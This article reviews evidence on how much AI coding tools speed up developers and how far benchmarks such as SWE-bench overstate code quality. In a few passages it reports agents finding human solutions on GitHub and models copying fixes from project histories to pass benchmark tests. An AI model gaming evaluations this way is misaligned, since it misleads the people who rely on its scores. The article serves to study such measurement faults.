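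GPT-5 also tended to overestimate how long work would take without AI. Its estimates were higher than the staff's own for most of the 34 samples of work they compared, and on average were within a factor of two or three of theirs. People also use Claude Code for only part of the day. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then has four hours of meetings gets through 20 hours' worth of work in eight, an overall speedup of 2.5 times.

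A survey is cheaper to run than a trial, and METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The smaller gain in value is consistent with people using AI for extra tasks that mattered less.

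These answers are hard to trust. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the questions. It could check public work by only two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

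If the survey's respondents overestimated their speed by the same proportion as developers in the first trial, a reported factor of 3 would really be about 2. But there is no good reason to expect the same error, so this only indicates how far off the survey could be.

Epoch AI avoided self-reports by examining merged code in the public repository for OpenAI's Codex. Three AI models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch used the middle estimate. Epoch added up these hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimated total exceeded 24 hours on 8.2% of these days, compared with 2.0% a year earlier and 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025.

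Doing 24 hours of work by hand in one day would leave no time for sleep, so the days with that much estimated work suggest a large effect. But the estimates are rough. On the typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true time was half the estimate, 24 hours of estimated work would take 12 hours, which a determined engineer could manage in a day without AI. Epoch also calls its figures an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. These engineers also build a coding agent for a living, so they are probably better than most at using one.

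### More code, but a smaller rise in releases

Records of what developers produce can cover far more people than a trial. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

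They studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; supervised agents, which work alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which complete a task and return a pull request. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, and the last column sums the effects of all three.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three, as a multiple of output before AI |
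|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what to release. If AI multiplies the incoming material by $A$ while the human effort stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

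$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ measures how much the stage depends on incoming material. If it is 0.5, 1% more material produces about 0.5% more output. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily extra material can make up for a lack of human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, so $\rho$ is −3. With $\theta$ at 0.5, twice as much code raises output at the next stage by 21%, and ten times as much raises it by 26%. Even an unlimited supply of code would still raise it by only about 26%, because the stage also needs human effort, which has not increased.

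One weakness of this comparison is that developers chose when to adopt AI, and might have done so just as they were about to get busier. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products that were not AI tools. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different computers. Timing might therefore explain some of the 109% rise in commits with supervised agents, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

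The small rise in releases is uncertain. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users, but the estimates for the other two supervised tools were close to zero, with wide margins of error. Counting releases can also understate gains in output, because releases vary in size. A team that publishes a new version every month will still publish twelve a year if AI doubles the number of new features in each. In contrast, AI's wordier code probably inflates the rise in lines of code.

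Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not rise in any. The extra apps may have been worse, or users may not have found them yet.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, provide separate evidence that code review is one of the bottlenecks. They compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times and found that AI raised coding productivity more than software output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The agents' work may have been worse than its volume suggested, or reviewers may have had trouble keeping up.

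### Two company rollouts in 2026

In early 2026, Microsoft gave its engineers two command-line agents, Claude Code and its own GitHub Copilot CLI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) used the output of engineers who never adopted either tool to predict what early adopters would have done without them. Over the next four months, adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, the estimated effect was close to zero, as it should have been.

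AI had been available in these engineers' code editors for years, so the 24% is the additional effect of the new agents. The effect would probably be larger compared with no AI at all. But the adopters chose to try the tools in the first week of the rollout and may have had more to gain than other engineers. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools.

The measured effect of a tool can depend heavily on who uses it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers merged 25% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. By contrast, Demirer and colleagues had found that commits rose 199% with Claude Code and 43% with GitHub's supervised agent. The GitHub products were different, but the tools probably also attracted different people and different work.

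In June 2025 the other company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double each engineer's merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers until April 2026, by which time the average had risen from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Other things at the company had also changed, so the study compared each developer before and after adoption with colleagues in the same month. It attributed a 46% rise to AI, most of which came with continued use.

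Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average increases of about 14% and 18% after adoption, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. Still, even with 196,212 pull requests to analyse, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of method.

The company also changed how it checked code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. At least one person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Reassuringly, developers did not have to undo changes more often, but some faults take longer to appear. If getting a pull request merged has become easier, the number merged is a weaker measure of useful work.

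AI's effect was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. This fits a conjecture in *Vibe Coding*, a review of the field by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), that gains are real on new code and shrink or reverse on mature code. The conjecture would help explain why developers on old projects were slower with AI in METR's first trial. But the company's newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference. METR's second experiment is also weak evidence against the conjecture, because the new recruits, some of whom had younger projects, saved less time than the returning developers.

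The two large observational studies also disagree about whether better models made developers more productive. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect of Claude Code on its earliest users rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The study by He and colleagues found no clear extra gain for AI users after that release or two others, but so few developers were still working without AI that the study could easily have missed one. It is therefore uncertain how closely real-world gains follow benchmark gains.

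### The best current estimate

The best estimate is that AI raised the number of accepted code changes by between a quarter and a half for experienced developers in early 2026, based mainly on Microsoft's 24% and the other company's 46%. The true effect could be as small as 10%, in line with the stricter analyses, or a doubling or more if the people and tasks missing from METR's experiment gained as much as some developers believe. The increase in finished, useful software was probably smaller than the increase in code changes.

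All of this evidence predates the strongest models of late 2026. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a newer randomised pilot, compared two Anthropic models. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains an AI model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. This suggests that AI kept getting more useful to developers during 2026, but the pilot had no group without AI, so it can't be used to measure the total gain.

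Because METR chose the task in the pilot, participants could not withhold the work on which AI would help them most. But this brought back an earlier problem, because the task was self-contained and had a clear goal that a computer can measure, much like a benchmark. If that format favours AI, the pilot's figure of 1.8 may overstate how much faster people would be at their usual work.

### When a benchmark and a field result disagree

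Field measurements thus have errors of their own, and these matter when researchers use them to check benchmarks. Suppose someone has turned a benchmark score into a forecast of how much time AI will save. In the notation used earlier, the forecast is $U + S + E_i$, where $U$ is the true saving, $S$ the error from the shared format and $E_i$ the error peculiar to that benchmark. A field study measures $U + M$, where $M$ is its own error. The gap between them is

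$$(U + S + E_i) - (U + M) = S + E_i - M$$

In the invented example, AI saved 30% of the developer's time, but the trial measured only 5% because the developer withheld four tasks. A forecast of 40% would seem 35 percentage points too high, when it was only 10 points too high and the other 25 points were the trial's error.

An error in a field study can also hide a real fault in a benchmark. If a study counted commits but ignored how much of the code was useful, its result might match an inflated forecast and seem to confirm it. Larger samples don't solve either problem.

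A gap between benchmark and field results is stronger evidence against the benchmark when it is larger than any plausible error in the field measurement, or when that error would have made the gap smaller. The developer results from 2025 and 2026 don't clearly meet either condition. A more direct check is to score the same piece of an agent's work twice, once with automatic tests and once by a person who would have to use it. The choice of tasks, the skill of the user and the time spent waiting are then the same for both scores, so they can't explain the difference.

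## Code that passes the tests but would not be accepted

METR has twice asked people to judge code that automatic tests had already graded. In August 2025, its staff reviewed a small set of changes to projects from the developer trial. In March 2026, it published a larger study in which maintainers of well-known Python projects reviewed the code. In both studies, much of the code that passed the tests was not good enough to merge. But audits of coding benchmarks have also found tests that fail good code, so the net error depends on which fault is more common.

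### Eighteen issues from the developer trial

For the August 2025 study, METR took 15 issues from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with about 8 million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about 100,000. The projects' developers had taken 20 minutes to four hours to complete each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR chose issues for which the human author had written tests, starting with the shortest.

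Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue in a basic scaffold, without seeing the tests. METR threw out several runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub. The agent passed all of the human author's tests in 38% of the remaining runs.

METR then picked one run per issue at random and reviewed 15 of them, but did not have time for the other three. The reviewers found that the project could not merge any of the 15 changes without substantial further work. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the fair comparison is a success rate of 27% by automatic grading and zero by human review.

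The reviewers looked for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% (of the nine that needed it) | 75% |
| Errors in formatting, style or data types | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor quality, such as wordy or fragile code | 64% | 50% |

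Every change had at least three of these problems, and three changes had all five. Apart from faults in the core function, the problems were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that failed. One of the four passing changes had a fault in its core function that the tests missed.

The result of zero out of 15 is less conclusive than it sounds, because an agent whose changes were acceptable 18% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in 15 attempts. Only four changes passed the tests, so the evidence about those is even weaker. If half of all such changes were acceptable, reviewers would still reject all four one time in 16. The reviewers also worked for METR, not for the projects, and they knew that an agent had written the code.

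Some of the failures may also be due more to the agent's instructions than to its ability. METR's prompt did not mention the project's documentation, and a developer could probably have fixed that omission by adding a sentence. But the prompt told the agent to run any style checks the project had, and 11 of the 15 changes still had errors in formatting, style or data types.

### A function that passed every test

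The task in one stdlib-js issue was to write a function that extracts part of a text, counting characters as a reader sees them. JavaScript's built-in function for this counts storage units instead, and most emoji take up two or more. If a text starts with a tulip emoji followed by a pizza emoji, the new function should return the pizza for the piece between positions 1 and 2. The built-in function returns half of the tulip, which takes up two units, and the result shows up on screen as a broken symbol.

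The agent's function finds the boundaries between visible characters, which in this text come after the second and fourth units, then cuts at those two boundaries and returns the pizza. The human author's function instead moves through the text one visible character at a time and collects the ones it needs. The human author's 26 tests cover ten kinds of input, including Hindi and Chinese text, family emoji and negative positions. The agent's version passed them all, and METR considers the two versions functionally identical.

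METR nevertheless found four of the five problems in the agent's change. The agent hadn't written adequate tests, the documentation fell short of the project's standards, and there were formatting errors. The code was also longer than necessary, because it counted the characters itself, although stdlib-js already had a function for that, and included unnecessary checks on the type of each input. These problems don't affect what the function returns, so tests of its output cannot detect them, but they matter to the people who have to maintain the code for years.

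METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix this change. In one of the Hypothesis issues, the agent's change failed two tests because it ignored special rules that users may set for a type, and METR estimated that repairing it would take 20 minutes. For another stdlib-js function, which applies an action to every item in a list, METR judged the core code correct but estimated 30 minutes of repairs. So a change that failed its tests was closer to being finished than one whose core code was correct, which a pass-or-fail score would not show.

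### Would the agent have saved any time?

Across all 15 changes, METR estimated an average of 42 minutes of repair. A person doing the whole issue took an average of 78 minutes (1.3 hours). If $c$ again stands for the minutes spent on prompting, waiting and checking, the agent saves time only if

$$c + 42 < 78$$

so the developer has 36 minutes for all three. For the four changes that passed the tests, the average repair was 26 minutes, which would leave 52. The true figure is probably lower, because agents tend to pass the tests on shorter issues, and those would have taken a person less than 78 minutes.

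Thirty-six minutes is plenty of time to write a prompt but may be tight for reviewing the result. The human solutions to these issues averaged more than 500 changed lines. To review an agent's change of that length in 36 minutes, a developer would have to read about 14 lines a minute and would have no time left for anything else. On these figures, the agent might have saved or added a little time, which makes the slowdown in the developer trial less puzzling.

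By the same figures, an agent whose changes are never mergeable can still be useful. If 42 of 78 minutes of work remain, the agent has done almost half. A developer who can do something else while it runs may well save time.

METR stresses that these estimates are rough. Its staff made them by comparing the agent's code with the finished human version, which a developer doing the repair would not have. If the average repair took an hour, only 18 minutes would be left for everything else.

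### Four maintainers and 296 pull requests

METR's March 2026 study used SWE-bench Verified, which checks for breakage by rerunning tests that passed before the repair. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for Epoch AI, explains that the grader runs only the test files that the human author changed. It cites research by Wang and colleagues, who ran the project's full set of tests and found that some changes that passed this check had broken something else.

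METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one from pytest, a testing tool. Their projects account for 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For its main comparison, METR used the 265 changes that had passed the tests and counted any change that failed them as a rejection. It used the other 31, which had failed, to check that assumption.

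These tasks were much smaller than those in the August 2025 study, with human solutions averaging about 17 changed lines. According to Brand and Denain, annotators estimated that an engineer who knew the code could fix 39% of the benchmark's problems in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour. A 17-line repair would presumably have fewer quality problems than a 500-line addition.

METR put the changes into private copies of the projects on GitHub and asked the maintainers to review them much as they normally would. It didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change, although they may sometimes have guessed from the style. They could not run the usual automatic checks because the code was years old, so METR told them the changes had passed the tests.

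METR also asked the reviewers to ignore missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. This favored the agents, because inadequate tests were the most common problem in the August 2025 study, affecting 14 of the 15 changes.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

Maintainers disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier decisions. To measure how much this affected the results, METR slipped in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, but rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

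METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If reviewers reject about a third of acceptable changes, a model whose changes were all acceptable would score 68%, which the adjustment raises to 100%. An acceptance rate of 34% becomes 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

Before the adjustment, the test score was on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the acceptance rate. After it, the gap was 24.2 points. These two gaps are enough to recover the average scores. If $P$ is the share of problems on which a model's change passed the tests and $M$ the share on which maintainers accepted it, then

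$$P - M = 34.9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2$$

which gives a $P$ of about 58 and an $M$ of about 23, or 33 after adjustment. In other words, the models passed the tests on 58% of the problems but produced acceptable code on about 33%. METR describes this as roughly half of the passing changes being unfit to merge. On these averages it is a little over 40%.

METR's margin of error for the gap leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which comes from only 47 reviews. The true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%. Dividing by those rates would give gaps of about 16 and 30 points, so the gap clearly exists, but its size is uncertain.

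The adjustment also treats every rejection of a human change as a mistake by the reviewer. Some of those rejections may have been sound, for example because the project's standards had risen since the original merge. On the other hand, the human changes had already been through review once, and their authors had often revised them in response. The models' changes were first attempts, so some of the 24 points reflect the lack of a chance to revise.

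Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Many rejections concerned code quality, such as poor style or failure to follow the project's conventions. In other cases, the change broke other code or did not fix the fault, even though it had passed the tests. The gap therefore reflects mistakes as well as matters of taste. It was about as large when METR counted every change that the maintainer considered at least 80% of the way to being mergeable as a success, so fussiness over final details can't explain it.

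The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since pytest and Sphinx had one maintainer each, nobody can tell whether the differences come from the projects or the maintainers.

METR also converted both scores into time horizons, meaning how long a repair takes a person when the model succeeds at it half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests but about eight minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR is confident that the tests make the horizon much too long, but it is less confident in the exact figures because the benchmark has few long tasks and gives their lengths only in broad ranges, so the calculation has to extrapolate.

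### Weak evidence that the gap is growing

METR fitted a straight line to each set of scores against the models' release dates to see whether the gap was growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates. The standard error was 5.5 points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to 20, which includes zero growth.

The result also depends on which models and projects the analysis includes. When METR kept only models that had been the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap grew by more than 20 points a year for both Sphinx and pytest but shrank by 12 points a year for scikit-learn. METR considers the evidence for growth weak, as would be expected with only five models.

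Even if the gap between test scores and the share of problems solved acceptably is growing, that would not mean the tests are becoming less reliable. Suppose that 58% of the changes that pass the tests are acceptable, whichever model wrote them. A model with a test score of 30 would then solve about 17% of problems acceptably, a gap of 13 points. A model with a test score of 60 would solve about 35% acceptably, a gap of 25 points. The gap roughly doubles even though a change that passes is just as likely to be acceptable. In this example, a forecaster would need to multiply every score by 0.58 rather than subtract a fixed number of points.

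The share of passing changes that maintainers accept may also change over time. METR's breakdown of the rejections suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which would raise that share. GPT-5, released between the two, was considerably weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

### One attempt and no feedback

METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. In both studies, the agents had one attempt at each problem and no reviewer feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the change. Both studies also used fairly simple scaffolds. METR thinks better prompts and more elicitation could fix many of the quality problems.

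*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026), a study of real pull requests by agents on GitHub, found that projects' acceptance of agents' changes was associated with the agents responding to reviewers' comments and revising their work towards what the reviewers wanted. Feedback may not explain the association, since reviewers may put more effort into changes that were promising to begin with. But the finding suggests that a test of first attempts underrates an agent that has a patient reviewer. Such an agent would need some of the reviewer's time, and neither METR study measured how much.

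The age of the models also limits the study. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that the newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study missed what many users saw as a jump in quality with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR says newer models might give different results.

### The nearest thing to a repeat with 2026 models

The closest follow-up with newer models comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of FrontierCode, which automatically grades agents' changes against maintainers' standards. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, they listed "blockers", the faults that would make them refuse a change outright. An agent passes only if its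 change has no blockers.

In one example, the task is to add a helper function to a C++ program and use it for every warning the program prints. Some warnings run to several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for only the first line and sent the remaining lines directly to the same place. The output is currently the same as if every line went through the helper. But if someone later changes the helper to send warnings to a log file, only the first line of each warning will go there. The maintainer counted this as a blocker.

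Models score far lower on FrontierCode than on SWE-bench Verified. According to Anthropic figures reported by Agentpedia, Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified but passed only 37.3% of the 100 hardest FrontierCode tasks. The later Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% and 48.8%, respectively. These gaps of 51 and 46 points are not comparable with METR's 24-point gap, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and Cognition selected its tasks to be hard. A direct comparison would require the number of changes that worked correctly but failed on quality, which Lu and colleagues do not report.

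Models are improving quickly by this measure too. On a weighted score that also credits good style, Opus 4.8 got 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and Fable 5 got 46.3%. By October 2026, LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6%. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the other two because it comes from a revised version that gives no credit to runs that looked up a solution online. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

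Models' ability to write mergeable code rose during 2026, and nothing suggests that it has hit a ceiling. To find out whether the gap between passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers has narrowed, people would have to review the newer models' changes, as METR's four maintainers did for the older ones.

### Tests that fail good code

METR's studies looked mainly at code that passed when it should have failed. Tests also sometimes reject correct code, which makes benchmarks understate what AI can do. The OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that the issue never mentioned, such as the function name in the Pylint example. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that nobody had asked for. Another 5.1% had various other faults.

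In one problem from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the tests cover more than the issue describes. The issue concerns a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division counts. It reports that the function sometimes leaves out zero when zero is a valid answer. An agent can fix that and still fail, because the human author's pull request also fixed two other issues and the tests cover all three.

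Estimates of how common such faults are vary widely. In 2025, Brand and Denain found 85 problems that none of the five best submissions to the benchmark had solved. They examined 40 of these and judged 14 to be invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark, and allowing for faults in problems that only one or two submissions had solved raises the figure to 10%. Their overall estimate was 5% to 10%.

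OpenAI's audit implies a higher rate. It found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems it audited (59.4%), so at least 16% of the 500 problems have such faults. OpenAI examined more problems than Brand and Denain did, so it probably caught faults that their sample missed. It may also have used a stricter definition of a fault.

These faults could in principle cancel out the overstatement that METR found. METR checked this with 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The maintainers would have accepted a failing change on one of the 27, or 3.7%. If that rate held for all the failures, METR's adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 22. The sample is small and METR didn't choose it at random, so the true rate could be as high as 19%, which would still leave a gap of about 12 points.

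This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because a problem can have an unfair test even when most of the changes that fail it are also wrong for some other reason. For the models METR studied, tests that let bad code through therefore affected the score more than tests that failed good code.

On other benchmarks, faulty tasks can lower scores more than they raise them. According to a thread that Backlist reposted, every model's score on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, rose by 6 to 12 points after its builders repaired 31% of the tasks.

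OpenAI traces many of these faults to building benchmarks from old pull requests. The original author wrote the tests to check one particular solution, not to recognise every good one. The issue text may also leave out much of what the solution needed to do, because contributors worked it out in discussion. Benchmarks built this way will tend to share these faults, so this is another correlated error, but it lowers scores.

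### What became of SWE-bench Verified

Faulty tests are especially harmful when models have seen the answers. In one Django problem, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning shows that it had learned about the setting from a later version of Django. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. An agent that did what the issues asked but hadn't seen the original fixes would have failed many of them.

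When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several programming languages. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 faulty tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July.

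Most of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro were tests that were too strict or instructions that left out something the tests required. But in 9.4% of all the tasks, the engineers judged that the main fault was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

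Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI still runs 484 of its 500 problems, and deletes the later history of each project so that agents can't look up the fix. Scores rose significantly in February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and raised the limits on how much text a model could process. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. METR's maintainers reviewed code from before the upgrade. METR guesses that a weaker scaffold lowers test scores and acceptance rates about equally, but it hasn't checked.

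Faults in the problems also make Claude Fable 5's score of 95.0% hard to interpret. The model failed only 25 of the 500 problems, but OpenAI found 82 with faults that it said made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Fable 5 must therefore have passed at least 57 of those 82. Either it remembered details of the original repairs, or it was good at guessing what the tests required, or many of the faults were less serious than OpenAI thought. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and none of them shows whether a maintainer would merge the code.

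## METR's time horizon and the effect of messy tasks

A score such as 95% on SWE-bench Verified gives little idea of how much harder a problem would have to be before the model began to fail. METR's time horizon estimates this by measuring a task's difficulty as the time it takes people to do it. It is one of the best-known measures of AI progress, and forecasters extend its trend to predict when AI will do work that takes people weeks or months. But METR's tasks share the format of other benchmarks, so the time horizon may overstate performance too. METR has checked for this by scoring how messy its tasks are and by giving agents some real work from its own projects.

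### How METR computes a time horizon

METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times skilled people took to complete it. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes 120, the task counts as 60 minutes long, which is the square root of 30 × 120. Agents then attempt the task several times, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. For tasks that give a range of scores, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

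For each agent, METR fits the curve

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance that the agent completes a task, $t$ is how long the task takes a human, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the expression in brackets is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, so the horizon is the task length at which predicted success is 50%.

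The same formula gives odds of success of $(h/t)^\beta$. If an agent has a 60-minute horizon and $\beta$ is 1, its odds are 4 to 1 (80%) on a 15-minute task and 1 to 4 (20%) on a four-hour task. Real agents behave roughly this way. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. Epoch AI extended the curve to 99% success, which cut a one-hour horizon to less than a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need about 300 varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

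A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though the agent usually finishes much faster. Its chance of success can differ widely between tasks of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something besides length must make some of these tasks much harder for it than others.

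Occasional failures on very easy tasks can also lengthen an agent's measured horizon, because they make the fitted curve shallower, which can move the 50% point to longer tasks. In a March 2026 note, METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

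### The task suite and its limits

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The shortest tasks, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, using rules the agent has to infer from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a financial trading simulator run 30 times faster. No task is longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that METR rates at eight hours or more, only five have measured human times, and the other 26 have estimates.

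The original tasks involve no other agents and few resource limits. Kwa and colleagues list further differences from real work: automatic scoring limits how open-ended the tasks can be, few tasks penalize a single mistake, and the environment usually changes only when the agent changes it, whereas a real website or customer may change during the work.

The table gives some time horizon estimates from the 1.1 suite. The first four are from January 2026, before METR corrected a fitting error that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The last is from March, as reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

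| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

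In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is below that limit but still very uncertain, and it drops to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the tasks whose solutions are public. Opus 4.5's five hours is therefore the most reliable of the recent figures in the table, though it could still be wrong by a factor of two.

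Adding more short tasks would not help measure Opus 4.6. According to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post from April 2026, the model passed 98% of its runs on the 82 tasks shorter than four minutes, so those results barely help in finding the task length at which it would pass half its runs. A METR employee agreed in the comments that the suite could not measure Opus 4.6 accurately, and explained that long tasks are hard to build even with plenty of money. METR had made a set of long programming tasks with Epoch AI, but models seem to have partly mastered the set while it was still in development.

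METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Progress on tasks that a program can check is still exponential, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. So the earlier readings stopped being useful because the models had reached the limit of what the suite could measure, not because their progress had slowed.

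### Scoring tasks for messiness

Kwa and colleagues wanted to know whether agents did better because the tasks were clean. They listed 16 features that make real work harder, and had two contractors and a researcher mark which ones each task had. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has. They left out tasks shorter than a minute.

Some of the features concern the environment, such as whether it changes while the agent works and whether a mistake would be irreversible. Others concern how clear the goal is. For example, a task might ask for a good small AI model and set an accuracy target. An agent could hit the target with a model that is too slow to be useful because it takes a minute to produce each word fragment. The task counts as messier if the agent has to notice unstated requirements such as speed and the scoring checks them. A task also counts as messier if the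 agent can't check an answer partway through or has to coordinate with others in real time.

The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored more than 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

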